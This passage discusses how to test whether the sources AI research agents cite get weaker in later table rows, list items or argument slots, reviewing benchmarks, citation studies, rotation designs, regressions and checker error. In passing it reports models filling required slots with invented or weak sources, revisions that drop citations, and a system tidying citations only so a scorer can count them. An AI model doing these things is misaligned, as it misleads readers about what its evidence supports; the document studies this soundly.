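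The grading software for Perplexity's *WANDR*, a benchmark for large collections of sourced facts, opens and judges the pages an agent submits. It also saves detailed diagnostics for each run. If these keep the agent's records in order, a researcher could sort the judgments by position and check whether later records are less well supported.

The same kind of analysis would work for the other benchmarks wherever the agents' tables are available. WideSearch matches rows by key, which loses their order, so the researcher would first have to number the rows in the order the agent wrote them. Every complete row contains one cell from each column, so averaging by row number gives each kind of fact equal weight. Comparing the first and last rows within each column would show whether any decline occurs in all columns or only in one, such as the source column.

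*DeepWeb-Bench* suits this because the prompt supplies the list of subjects, so the agent doesn't choose which rows to include. For each model, its 100 tables give 800 cells at each row position. If the cells were independent, each average would be accurate to within about 3.5 points, enough to detect a steep decline. The published release includes the questions, scoring rules and software, so researchers can rerun models and save the resulting tables.

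*DeepWeb-Bench* stops an agent after 200 tool calls or 30 minutes and gives zero for unanswered cells. An agent that works from top to bottom could score worst in the last rows only because it reached a limit, so the analysis should count blanks separately from wrong answers.

The printed order may also differ from the order of writing. Web2BigTable gives each of up to ten agents about 10 to 20 items, has them work in parallel, and then joins their outputs, so row 41 of the finished table could be the first row that one agent wrote. If position matters within each agent's output, accuracy should fall through each piece and recover at the start of the next. Averaging over the top and bottom halves of the table would miss this pattern.

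## Argument templates and cited research reports

Argument templates give a model a slot for each part of an argument, often following a scheme that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in 1958. Because the parts depend on one another, a bad entry in one slot can spoil a good entry in another, whereas a wrong cell in a table needn't affect the cell beside it.

### Toulmin's six parts

*GroundWork* (2026) uses the scheme to connect a model's reasoning with a collection of documents, and gives the example of a city debating protected bike lanes. The last column below adds the evidence each part would need.

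| Part | Purpose | Bike-lane example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | States the conclusion | The city should build protected bike lanes | The other parts supply it |
| Data (or grounds) | Supports the claim | Streets with protected lanes have fewer cyclist injuries | Injury counts with and without lanes |
| Warrant | Explains why the data matter | Safer infrastructure reduces the risk of crashes | The backing supplies it |
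| Backing | Supports the warrant | Safety studies and design guidelines | The studies themselves |
| Qualifier | Limits the claim | Especially on busy urban corridors | A larger effect on those roads |
| Rebuttal | Describes when the claim may fail | Not where losing a traffic lane would disrupt emergency access | Delays to ambulances or fire engines |

Teaching guides disagree about which of Toulmin's six parts an argument must have. Cal State's *Elements of Argument* lists the claim, data and warrant as essential and the other three as sometimes unnecessary. CIRIS's *Toulmin's model of Argumentation* calls for all six to be present somewhere. *TRACE* (2026), a scheme for auditing the reasoning of AI agents, allows empty parts. A deductively valid argument has no real qualifier or rebuttal, so under TRACE a good record marks both as absent instead of containing invented content. A developer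 who turns Toulmin's scheme into a form with six required text fields is following the strictest of these versions.

Scoring can also make a part of an argument compulsory. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), a GPT-4o judge grades the logic of a model's advice from 1 to 5, partly by checking whether it addresses trade-offs (the rebuttal) and constraints (the qualifier). Those checks suit the value conflicts the judge was meant for, but a model trained on such a judge's scores might learn to add a rebuttal to every answer.

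Requiring a rebuttal makes sense because most real arguments, as *TRACE* points out, show only the claim and the data, and a required slot may prompt a model to look for an objection that the author left out. But the requirement causes problems when nobody knows of a serious objection. If a template requires a sourced rebuttal to "Drunk driving raises the risk of a crash", a model can easily write "not for experienced drinkers", and a web search might find an interview in which a bar owner says so. The page exists, is on topic, and supports the sentence, so the citation fails only on reliability. Weak sources are likely in this slot because few people who have studied the question would defend the objection.

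Filler in the rebuttal slot can then weaken the claim. ICAR's *Layout of Argument (Toulmin)* describes a qualifier as reflecting substantial rebuttals, rather than softening a claim to save face. If the model adjusts its qualifier to fit the bar owner's objection, the sound claim that drunk driving raises the risk of a crash becomes the weaker "Drunk driving usually raises the risk of a crash".

When the rebuttal slot takes free text, the model can write "no serious objection known", as GPT-5.5 wrote disclaimers in the quotation field of *PhantomFill*. Requiring a link beside the rebuttal removes that option. The rebuttal also usually comes last, so a weak source there could be due to either the slot's position or the requirement to give a source.

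No study seems to have scored the sources for each part of an argument separately, so the idea that forced rebuttals attract weak sources is a prediction based on the results for required fields. The nearest research rates the reasoning instead. *WarrantScore* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which two experts accepted 61.7% of the warrants written by GPT-4 and 45.5% of those written by people. An unrelated paper also called *TRACE* (2026) grades how a model's reasoning moves between parts of an argument, counting a step from a rebuttal back to the claim as good and a loop of qualifiers as bad.

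### Evidence first or claim first

Templates generally put the claim before the data, as the council's table does. A writer who finds the evidence first can fit the claim to it. A writer who starts with "Speed cameras cut deaths by half" and then finds that the best review reports a reduction of a fifth has to change the claim, cite the review for something it doesn't support, or look for a worse source that reports half. A model that fills slots in order can't change the claim once it has written it.

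Researchers have mostly made a slightly different comparison, between models that cite while writing and models that add citations to a finished text. A model that cites while writing may already have the documents in its context, even though the citation usually follows the sentence. Citations can also be added afterwards without searching for a page that agrees. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes methods that use the model's internal signals to trace a finished sentence to its sources.

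Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, tested four kinds of method for each approach, almost all with Llama 3.1 8B. They measured coverage, the share of the correct citations that appear in the answer, and correctness, which combines precision and recall. These are the results they highlight:

| Dataset | Coverage, citing while writing | Coverage, citing afterwards | Correctness, citing while writing | Correctness, citing afterwards |
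|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (open questions) | 37% | 75% | 21% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65% | 78% | 12% | 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97% | 99% | 27% | 26% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 27% | 74% | 94% | 75% |

Citing afterwards gave better coverage on every dataset, but lower correctness on FEVER. The FEVER figures are puzzling because coverage and recall have nearly the same definition here. If recall were 27%, correctness could not exceed 43%, even with perfect precision. The 94% correctness probably comes from a narrower set, such as answers that contained a citation. In that case, the model that cited while writing rarely gave citations, but those it gave were usually correct.

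The methods also differ in more than timing. On ALCE, the advanced method for citing afterwards verified its citations, which could explain part of its lead. Giving the model retrieved documents made a bigger difference than timing in most of these comparisons. On FEVER, retrieval raised the correctness of citing while writing from 27% to 77%. Two expert annotators found every claim properly supported in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards and 69% of answers cited during writing.

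*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, June 2026) tested a stricter format on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each claim must be followed by a document's identifier and a word-for-word quotation from that document. In the "posthoc" version, despite its name, the model cites while writing, and software then replaces any misquotation with the closest passage in the cited document. A separate baseline tests citing afterwards. In it, Gemma writes an answer without citations, and a search program then matches its sentences to passages. The table compares this baseline with Gemma's repaired inline citations. The first two measures are F1 scores, and the third is the similarity in meaning between a claim and its quotation.

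| Measure | Citations | ASQA (general) | BioASQ (medicine) | ExpertQA (32 fields) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right documents | while writing | 53.2 | 43.4 | 44.2 |
| | afterwards | 93.7 | 47.4 | 82.5 |
| Right passages | while writing | 41.8 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| | afterwards | 75.1 | 16.8 | 32.7 |
| Similarity to the claim | while writing | 73.5 | 71.9 | 69.0 |
| | afterwards | 42.9 | 57.3 | 42.4 |

Citing after writing found more of the right documents, though ASQA questions come with only 1.6 documents on average, so there are few wrong ones to choose. Its advantage in finding the right passage was large only on ASQA. Citing while writing had better similarity scores, but Yeginbergen and colleagues warn that a model writing the claim and the quotation together will tend to make them sound alike, whether or not the quotation proves the claim.

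On yes/no questions, models tended to answer immediately, add one or two uncited sentences, and then begin to cite sources. The verdict, which a reader most needs to check, was therefore the part most likely to lack a source, whereas the usual worry is about late slots.

When the format was enforced or repaired, the software rejected invalid citations and let the model try again up to three times. If every attempt failed, it returned "Cannot answer using provided documents." This escape value doesn't depend on the model reporting that it can't answer. But the software returned it around 40% of the time on ASQA, even though the researchers had removed the questions whose documents lacked explicit evidence, so many of these non-answers were probably unnecessary. Non-answers may also help explain why scores on BioASQ's yes/no questions fell from 81.8 with the prompt alone to 63.9 with enforcement.

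Citations can also be added after writing purely for a scorer. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that writes fact-checking articles for a competition. After the article is finished, a program cleans up its citations and handles sources that the article names but never cites. The team says this program makes citations countable but doesn't check whether they support their sentences.

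### The order of citations in search answers

AI search services answer in prose, so their citations have an order even without a template. Zhen, Liu and colleagues analyzed 160,860 citations from four services in *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (July 2026). Only DeepSeek and Tencent Yuanbao mark where the text uses each source, so the results on order cover just those two. The correlations below range from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that the measured quantity falls as a source appears later.

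| Quantity compared with order of appearance | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Number of times the answer cites the source | −0.316 |
| Share of paragraphs that cite it | −0.296 |
| Similarity between the source and the answer | −0.049 |
| The website's search-engine score | −0.010 (not significant) |

A source that appears early has more text left in which to appear again, so the top two rows don't show that later sources are worse. In a ten-sentence answer where every source has a 10% chance of being cited again in each later sentence, a source introduced in the first sentence will average 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 citations, and one introduced in the ninth will average 1.1, even if the two are equally good. Dividing repeat citations by the number of sentences remaining would remove this advantage.

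The similarity score is closer to a measure of quality, and it hardly changes with position. A language model assigned it by comparing the source with the answer, not with the user's question. But the score doesn't measure whether the source supports the answer, since a page can closely resemble an answer while giving a different figure.

The website score is a poor measure of reliability. It combines factors such as the number of pages a search engine has indexed and the age of the site's registration, and it averages lower for government sites (0.366) than for social media and independent creators (0.525). Zhen and colleagues also recorded each source's site type, so they could check whether government pages tend to appear before social media posts, but they don't report this. It is still unclear whether later citations come from less reliable sources.

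Of the 57,558 citations from DeepSeek and Yuanbao, 39.3% appeared only in the source list, and these were less similar to the answer (0.168) than those cited in the text (0.259). A long source list can therefore contain much padding even when every sentence has a suitable citation.

### Does a higher search result get cited more?

The order in which a model receives documents could affect which ones it cites. In the June 2026 study, 81.8% of citations on BioASQ went to the first two of five documents, compared with 40% if citations were spread evenly. Yeginbergen and colleagues call this a bias towards early documents, but they don't report shuffling the order, so the first two may have been more useful.

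Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, tested the effect of order directly. They had a GPT-5.4 agent search the web and answer 129 everyday questions. The share of documents it cited fell steadily with their rank in the search results:

| Rank in the search results | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents cited | 85.1% | 66.0% | 54.0% | 49.8% | 42.8% |

Search engines try to put the best pages first, so this decline would appear even if the model ignored order. Selvam and Ghosh therefore selected 113 pairs of documents, each pair drawn from the same search and supporting the same fact. They swapped the two documents, kept the rest of the agent's history fixed, and had the model write its answer again. A document's chance of being cited was 7.9 points greater when it was the higher of the two, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.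 In another 56 pairs, the effect was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of 5.4.

The comparison with the 42.3-point fall from rank 1 to rank 5 slightly exaggerates the contrast, because many swaps moved a document only one or two places. But in the additional 56 pairs, even swaps between the top and bottom of the results had almost no effect. For this model, most of the decline seems to come from which pages rank highly.

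The layout of the source had a clearer effect. When Selvam and Ghosh rewrote a document with headings and lists instead of continuous prose, the answer cited it 0.50 more times on average, without citing the competing document less. However, the two versions also differed somewhat in wording, and changing only the layout gave inconsistent results. Even with identical inputs, 15% of the model's decisions about whether to cite a document changed when it answered again.

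The pattern in ChatGPT is similar. For *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (October 2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues ran 80 questions 20 times each on two versions of the service. If one cited and one uncited page are picked at random from the same run, the cited page ranks higher about 56% of the time in GPT-5.3 Instant and 62% in GPT-5.5 Instant, where 50% would be chance. Pages beyond position 15 were still cited 24.0% and 19.0% of the time, respectively. The study's averages imply overall citation rates of at most about 30% and 28%, so pages in low positions were only moderately less likely to be cited. These rates include some supporting pages that users never see listed separately.

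How often the same page turned up in the other 19 runs was a better predictor. Over 40% of the pages that ChatGPT retrieved for a question appeared in only one run. Two people who ask the same question may therefore get different evidence in the same slot because their search results differ, regardless of how the model uses those results.

### Errors by agent role

In a research agent, the model that writes a slot may never have seen the source. In many systems, searchers read and summarise pages, researchers combine the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Some also have a planner that drafts the outline or a reporter that writes chapters. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, August 2026) examines three open-source systems on 20 tasks from *DeepResearch Bench*.

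They compared sampled sentences from each agent with the material that agent had received, and looked for four kinds of mistake: stating something the material didn't support, using information that had arrived without a citation, dropping all the citations, and keeping too few of them. They then traced errors in the final reports back to an agent. GPT-5 mini made these judgments and matched human labels on 76% of 50 sentences.

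| System | Agent | Its sentences with a mistake | Its share of final errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Planner | 22.0% | 0% |
| | Searcher (summaries) | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| | Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher (summaries) | 0.9% | 0% |
| | Researcher | 46.6% | 0% |
| | Reporter | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| | Orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | Searcher (summaries) | 14.9% | 0% |
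| | Researcher | 50.0% | 0% |
| | Orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |

AI-Q's researcher agent makes mistakes more than twice as often as its orchestrator, yet the orchestrator accounts for most of the errors in the final report. The tracing method may overstate the orchestrator's share because it starts with the agent that wrote the final sentence and stops at the first mistake it finds. If the researcher invents a statistic and the orchestrator repeats it but drops the citation, the method records only a citation error by the orchestrator.

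The kind of error seems to depend on model strength. AI-Q and MS-Agent use stronger models for the orchestrator than for the agents below it, and most of their final errors concern citations. TrajectoryKit runs one small model throughout, and 95% of its final errors are unsupported statements, often a precise figure attached to a source that doesn't contain it.

Agents that handled one document at a time did best. Only 3.8% of the excerpts that AI-Q's searcher copied from pages had a problem, compared with 62.0% of sentences in its summaries of several pages. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave the orchestrator the excerpts instead of the researcher's notes, and the share of sentences with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling the orchestrator "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations" had a similar result (69.6%). With standard errors of 3 to 4 points on each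 figure, either gain could be due to chance.

The outline is worth testing separately. MS-Agent's orchestrator plans the report before any search, so each heading resembles a required slot created before anyone knows whether evidence for it exists. Hirsch and colleagues didn't compare early and late outlines. They also excluded table cells and didn't separate errors by section, so their results don't show whether the last sections of a report have worse evidence than the first.

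### Citations lost in revision

Users often ask for changes to a finished report, and the agent then rewrites many of the slots. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (January 2026), Chen, Li and colleagues measured how this affects the citations. They asked agents to add or correct one point, to change the format (such as by adding bullet points or a short summary), or simply to reflect on the report and revise it. The table shows the share of cited claims that the cited pages support, averaged over three sets of questions, and the change in points after one revision.

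| Agent | First draft | After reflection | After a content request | After a format request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (o4-mini) | 69.1% | −6.6 | −14.5 | −14.4 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 74.5% | −61.3 | −19.5 | −33.8 |
| LangChain | 76.4% | −5.5 | −6.9 | −3.6 |
| DR Tulu | 69.0% | −4.1 | −4.8 | −2.3 |

The format requests are the most revealing because they required no new facts. The agents usually carried them out, but average support still fell for all four, though DR Tulu's rose slightly on one set of questions. Format requests also damaged about 21% of the points the earlier drafts had covered.

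Sonar's score fell from 74.5% to 13% after reflection, mostly because it dropped citations. In 68% of cases, its revised report had none. If those reports count as zero, they alone would lower the score to about 24%.

Chen, Li and colleagues tried either turning each request into a detailed editing plan or handing the revision to a separate model. Both methods protected the content better, but neither reliably protected the citations. For OpenAI's agent, support fell by 22.2 points after a content request with neither method, 26.3 with a plan and 30.4 with the separate model. These agents date from 2025, and newer ones may revise more carefully.

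Structured output is easier to revise than prose. If the council wants a better source for roundabouts, a program can send the model only that row and leave the other cells untouched. The program can also change the table's layout without using a model.

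## Separating position from ordering, difficulty and checker error

In the reference lists that Chen and colleagues collected, average title accuracy works out at 44.7% for references 1 to 5 and 19.1% for references 11 to 15. It is tempting to conclude that coming late made the later references worse. But that conclusion also needs every premise in this table:

| Premise | Objection | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
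| The checker is equally accurate on early and late slots | It may reject more good citations in late slots | Compare it with human labels at each position |
| The same outputs supply the early and the late slots | Only long outputs have late slots | Fix the output length |
| Early and late slots ask equally hard questions | Prompts often start with central topics and end with details | Rotate the questions through the positions |
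| The model did not choose which entry goes where | It may list its best items first | Assign the contents to positions in advance |
| The model was equally free to leave early and late slots empty | Evidence that runs out leaves the forced slots at the end | Cross required with optional |

If any one of these premises is false, scores can fall from the first slot to the last without a position effect.

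Differences in answer length can make support appear to decline by slot position when it doesn't. Suppose half of a model's answers have five slots with 90% support throughout, and the other half have ten slots with 70% support throughout. Slots 1 to 5 then average 80% and slots 6 to 10 average 70%, although support is level within every answer. Length differences can also hide a real decline if a model writes long lists only on topics it handles well, because its late slots then come mostly from easy topics.

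### Best-first ordering

Suppose the council's official asks for six sources on speed cameras, and the model can recall exactly six. Their chances of supporting the claim are 95%, 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 55%. The table gives the percentage of sound sources in each slot, over many such lists:

| Order | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 | Slot 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
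| Random | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Best first | 95 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 55 | 75 |
| Best first in half the lists, random in the rest | 85 | 82.5 | 77.5 | 72.5 | 67.5 | 65 | 75 |

Although the six sources are the same in every row, sorting them produces a 40-point decline, and sorting them only half the time produces a 20-point decline.

Older experiments suggest that models sort their answers to some extent. In *Crafting In-context Examples according to LMs' Parametric Knowledge*, Lee, Atreya and colleagues (2023) gave Llama 2 five worked examples followed by a question with several correct answers. They ranked the correct answers by how probable the model found each one, as a measure of how well it knew them. When the examples listed their answers in random order, the model's answers ran from better known to less known 52% to 66% of the time, depending on the dataset. A model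 with no preference would score about 50%, so the tendency was weak on some datasets.

The order of answers in the examples changed the order of the model's answers. When the answers in the examples were alphabetical, about 94% of the model's ordering was too. An experimenter could use alphabetical examples to stop a model from putting its best items first. However, these examples also led the model to give 1.5 more answers on average than randomly ordered ones did, so the experimenter would have to hold the number of answers constant as well.

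Models may also sort by fame, which is different from sorting by confidence. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring*, had a model list up to 20 plausible but wrong answers to a question and rate each one's plausibility. Answers with more Wikipedia page views tended to come earlier, but the order had no significant correlation with the model's own plausibility ratings. Wrong answers to quiz questions are very different from citations, but models cite famous papers more accurately, so citation accuracy would decline down a list that runs from famous to obscure even if the model didn't sort by confidence.

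Neighboring items in a long list can also share a theme. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) describes a list of 200 invented city names in which numbers 66 to 69 were Springdale, Summerwind, Autumnwood and Winterfell. It also reports that newer models sometimes divide a list of 50 items into five themed groups of ten without being asked. The last ten references in a list of 50 might therefore all concern one obscure subtopic.

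Best-first ordering can help a reader who checks only the first three of six sources, because 88% of those three are sound in the sorted list instead of 75%. A council that needs all six gets 4.5 sound sources on average in either order.

The decline becomes a defect when the last entries are too weak to belong in the list. The remedy is to ask for a shorter list or let the model stop early. Requesting the sixth source separately would not improve it. A decline can also mislead readers who don't expect one. Few people would assume that the last row of a table is the least reliable, although many would assume that a numbered list starts with the best items.

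### Rotating the entries

To remove the model's choice, the experimenter decides in advance which content goes in which slot and then changes the order from one output to the next. With four policies, four outputs are enough for every policy to appear once in every position:

| Output | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Row 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speed cameras | Roundabouts | Cycle lanes | Speed limits |
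| 2 | Roundabouts | Speed limits | Speed cameras | Cycle lanes |
| 3 | Speed limits | Cycle lanes | Roundabouts | Speed cameras |
| 4 | Cycle lanes | Speed cameras | Speed limits | Roundabouts |

Statisticians call this arrangement a Latin square. Suppose the model finds sound evidence for 95% of claims about speed cameras, 85% for roundabouts, 75% for speed limits and 65% for cycle lanes, whichever row they appear in. Every row position then averages 80%. If the averages instead fall from 80% in row 1 to 65% in row 4, the difficulty of the policies can't explain the drop.

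In the square above, each policy comes directly after each of the others exactly once, which spreads any effect of one row on the next evenly across the policies. Moving the first policy to the end each time would also give a Latin square, but roundabouts would follow speed cameras in three of the four outputs. If errors about speed cameras tend to cause errors in the next row, roundabouts would then be affected most.

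Rotation works for a table whose rows the prompt specifies, but not for a request such as "list ten papers on road safety", because the model picks the papers as it writes. One solution is to have the model list ten titles first. The experimenter then puts them in several different orders and asks for a finding and a link for each. Because the titles are already fixed, the second step can show how position affects the findings and links. This method doesn't measure any effect of position on the choice of titles, which the experimenter would have to study separately.

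Columns are harder to rotate than rows because moving the source in front of the claim also changes the task. It is usually better to leave the columns in place and compare slots within each column. Rotation controls only the order of the final answer, since a model that reasons first may draft the rows in a different order.

The prompt fixes the length by asking for the same number of rows every time, and the experimenter keeps any outputs that stop early. Each topic needs enough good evidence to fill all the rows. Otherwise, the fixed length forces the model to fill some slots without good evidence, and these slots tend to come last.

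The last remedy is to run each order twice, once with null forbidden and once with null allowed, keeping the prompt and fields otherwise the same. With the square above, that makes eight outputs for each set of policies. Every policy then appears in every position under both conditions, so the experimenter can estimate the effect of position, the effect of obligation, and any interaction between them.

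Blanks complicate the scoring. Suppose the model with six sources on speed cameras leaves out the two weakest when it may. The expected results are:

| Result per list | All six required | Blanks allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Sound sources | 4.50 | 3.35 |
| Unsound sources | 1.50 | 0.65 |
| Blanks | 0 | 2 |
| Share of the given sources that are sound | 75% | 84% |

The last row suggests that allowing blanks improved the sources, but the four that remain are the same as before. Making all six slots required gained the council 1.15 sound sources and cost it 0.85 unsound ones. Counting sound and unsound sources separately shows this trade, while the percentage hides it. (A slot with no correct entry needs different scoring, because a blank is then the right answer.)

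### A regression with both effects

With many topics, fields and models, a table of averages becomes hard to read, and a few unusual topics can distort it. A logistic regression estimates all the effects together. Let *p* be the chance that a slot contains no unsound source, so that blanks count as harmless. Then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_P P + \beta_R R + \beta_{PR} P R + u_{\text{topic}} + v_{\text{field}} + w_{\text{model}}$$

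where *P* is the slot's position, running from 0 for the first slot to 1 for the last, and *R* is 1 if the slot is required and 0 if it is optional. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. It can take any value, so the model never predicts a chance below 0% or above 100%.

| Term | Meaning | Hypothetical value |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Log-odds for an optional first slot | 1.73 |
| β_P | Change from first to last slot when slots are optional | −0.64 |
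| β_R | Change when the first slot becomes required | −0.35 |
| β_PR | Extra change when a slot is both last and required | −0.75 |
| *u* | How much easier or harder a topic is than average | one value per topic |
| *v* | How much easier or harder a field is than average | one value per field |
| *w* | How much better or worse a model is than average | one value per model |

For an average topic, field and model, these values give 85% for an optional first slot, 75% for an optional last slot, 80% for a required first slot and 50% for a required last slot. Without the interaction β_PR, the last figure would be 68%. In this example, making the slot last lowers the figure by 10 points and making it required lowers it by 5, but doing both lowers it by 35. That pattern would fit a model that stops when it runs out of evidence if the remaining slots are optional, but invents sources if they are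 required.

The last three terms are varying intercepts. For topics, the regression treats them as a sample from a larger population and estimates both a value for each topic and how much topics differ. A topic with only a few slots gets a value pulled towards the average, which limits the influence of chance results in a single topic. With only two or three models, there is too little data to estimate how much models differ, so it is simpler to give each one an ordinary coefficient.

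In the equation, the log-odds change linearly from the first slot to the last, so it would describe the step at the third reference badly. Using a separate coefficient for each position fixes this but requires more data. The experimenter may also want to let β_P differ between models, because pooling them can hide their differences.

No regression can make up for a missing rotation. The topic term adjusts for how difficult speed cameras are as a subject, but not for the model putting its best speed-camera source first.

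### How many slots a test needs

Suppose the experimenter wants to detect a fall from 85% to 75%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding the fall if it is real. If all slots are independent, the number needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,[\,0.85 \times 0.15 + 0.75 \times 0.25\,]}{(0.85 - 0.75)^2} \approx 247$$

where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. So the test takes about 250 slots per group.

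Slots in the same output are not independent. If a search went badly or the model misread the topic, the whole table may suffer. When each output has *m* slots and any two of them have correlation ρ, a comparison between two sets of outputs needs more slots by a factor of

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

For ten slots and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each group needs about 470 slots, or 47 outputs. This applies to the effect of obligation if the slots in each output are either all required or all optional, in which case the experimenter needs 47 outputs of each kind, 94 in total.

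Measuring the effect of position takes fewer outputs, because every output has both early and late slots. If a bad search lowers the whole table by 20 points, both halves fall, and subtracting one half's score from the other's removes the shared drop. Comparing the first five slots with the last five in each output therefore takes about 225 slots in each half, or 45 outputs in total, slightly fewer than if the slots were independent.

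Estimating the interaction requires the most data because it is a difference between two differences, and so includes random error from four groups. If the slots are independent, finding a 10-point interaction takes about 500 slots in each group, or 2,000 in all, compared with 500 for a simple comparison of two groups.

Chen and colleagues treat each model's 12,000 references as independent, although each topic supplies 240 of them. If two references on the same topic had a correlation of 0.1, the variance of a model's average accuracy would be 1 + 239 × 0.1 = 24.9 times as large as under independence, and the 12,000 references would estimate that average only as precisely as about 480 independent ones. This correlation affects their comparison between positions much less, because every topic supplies both early and late references.

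Repeat citations cause a similar problem. In the search answers that Zhen and colleagues analysed, the first source accounted for 25.5% of all inline citations on average. Counting each of those citations as a separate slot would test the same source repeatedly, so one poor choice of first source would look like many errors.

### How reliable are the checkers?

All of this depends on being able to tell sound sources from unsound ones. Few experimenters can read thousands of cited pages, so most rely on automatic checkers.

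The first large comparison of such checkers was *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024), which combined seven datasets in which people had judged whether evidence supports a claim. Half of the examples in each were supported. Even after training on the task, GPT-3.5 reached a macro-F1 of only about 80%. (Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, so a checker can't do well by always giving the same verdict.)

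Error rates varied widely with the kind of text. On one dataset of expert questions, GPT-4 without step-by-step reasoning wrongly accepted 32.8% of all examples, which is about two thirds of the unsupported claims, since half of the examples were unsupported. On a dataset with short claims, it accepted about 31% of the unsupported claims. Checkers generally did worse where the evidence was long. Li, Yue and colleagues reviewed more than 300 of GPT-3.5's errors and attributed over 66% to missed details, such as a number or an event, and another 26.8% to the human annotators having seen the whole web page while the model saw only an extract.

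Newer checkers are better at catching errors, but they reject many good citations. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight models on a long report covering 25 subjects. They had edited about 60% of its cited claims to introduce errors, and people reviewed the correct verdict for every claim. On average, the models caught at least 86% of each kind of edited claim, but they also rejected between 18% (GPT-5.4-mini) and 47% (GPT-OSS-120B) of the claims that the cited page did support. These rejection rates are rough because they come from about 115 supported claims in a single document. GPT-5-mini scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on judging whether a source was relevant, even though Opus cost about 23 times as much per decision.

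A checker's strictness alone can change the result of a study. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared five checkers on the same AI-written answers about scientific papers. The share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending only on the checker. In a closer comparison of three of the checkers, 60% to 80% of the citations that one flagged were acceptable to another. Goo and colleagues conclude that unsupported-citation rates can be compared only if they come from the same checker and procedure.

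A checker that works well on one kind of text may fail on another. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) tested eight automatic scorers on four of the datasets in *AttributionBench* in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*. They measured the chance that a scorer ranks a random supported claim above a random unsupported one, so guessing would score 0.50. One natural language inference model scored 0.90 on short claims, the best of the eight, but 0.53 on a set of long answers. BERTScore, which compares the wording of two texts, scored 0.69 on the first set and 0.91 on the second. Picking the scorer with the best average on three datasets and using it on the fourth did worse than using the inference model on all four.

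Agreement between two checkers doesn't prove that either is right. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 judge 160 claims. The two models agreed closely with each other (chance-corrected agreement of 0.83) but only moderately with people (about 0.47).

These studies don't report error rates by slot position in their main results, so it is unclear whether checkers err more on late slots. They might, because a late cell may refer to "this policy" or "the same study", which a checker that reads only that cell can't interpret, and because closing sentences often combine several sources. The relevance judge that Onweller and colleagues used reads only the first 5,000 characters of each page. If an agent cites opening summaries early in its report and details from further down the pages later, the judge will miss more of the relevant material for the later claims. Goo and colleagues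 warn that cutting passages short raises the apparent rate of unsupported citations several times over.

The experimenter can remove some of these problems before scoring. Each claim should make sense alone, and the checker should see the full page and receive the slots one at a time, in random order and without row numbers. It is also safer if the checker is a different model from the one that wrote the output. *Bouba Beats Kiki* found that a model comparing city names it had invented preferred the ones it had listed earlier.

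### From the observed score to the true one

Two error rates describe a checker that answers yes or no. Let *q*₁ be the share of good citations that it accepts and *q*₀ the share of bad citations that it catches. If a fraction θ of the citations is truly good, the checker accepts θ*q*₁ of all citations correctly and (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀) wrongly. The observed score is therefore

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1 - \theta)(1 - q_0)$$

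Solving for θ gives the true score:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical tests. The two error rates come from a calibration set, a sample of citations that people have also judged.

Suppose true support is 80% in every slot of a table. The checker catches 80% of bad citations throughout, but the share of good citations it accepts falls from 95% in early slots to 85% in late ones. The observed scores are

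$$p_{\text{early}} = 0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 80\%$$

$$p_{\text{late}} = 0.8 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 72\%$$

The evidence appears to get 8 points worse, although it has not changed. The early score happens to be correct because the checker's errors cancel out. It wrongly rejected 4% of the citations and wrongly accepted another 4%.

Collecting more data makes this mistake more convincing. With 10,000 independent slots in each group, the 95% interval for the decline would run from about 7 to 9 points. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) shows that checker error can even reverse the direction of a result. In one example, a product change improves the true success rate by 2.0 points, but the checker's acceptance rate for good outputs is 3 points lower for the new version, so the measured effect is −0.25 points.

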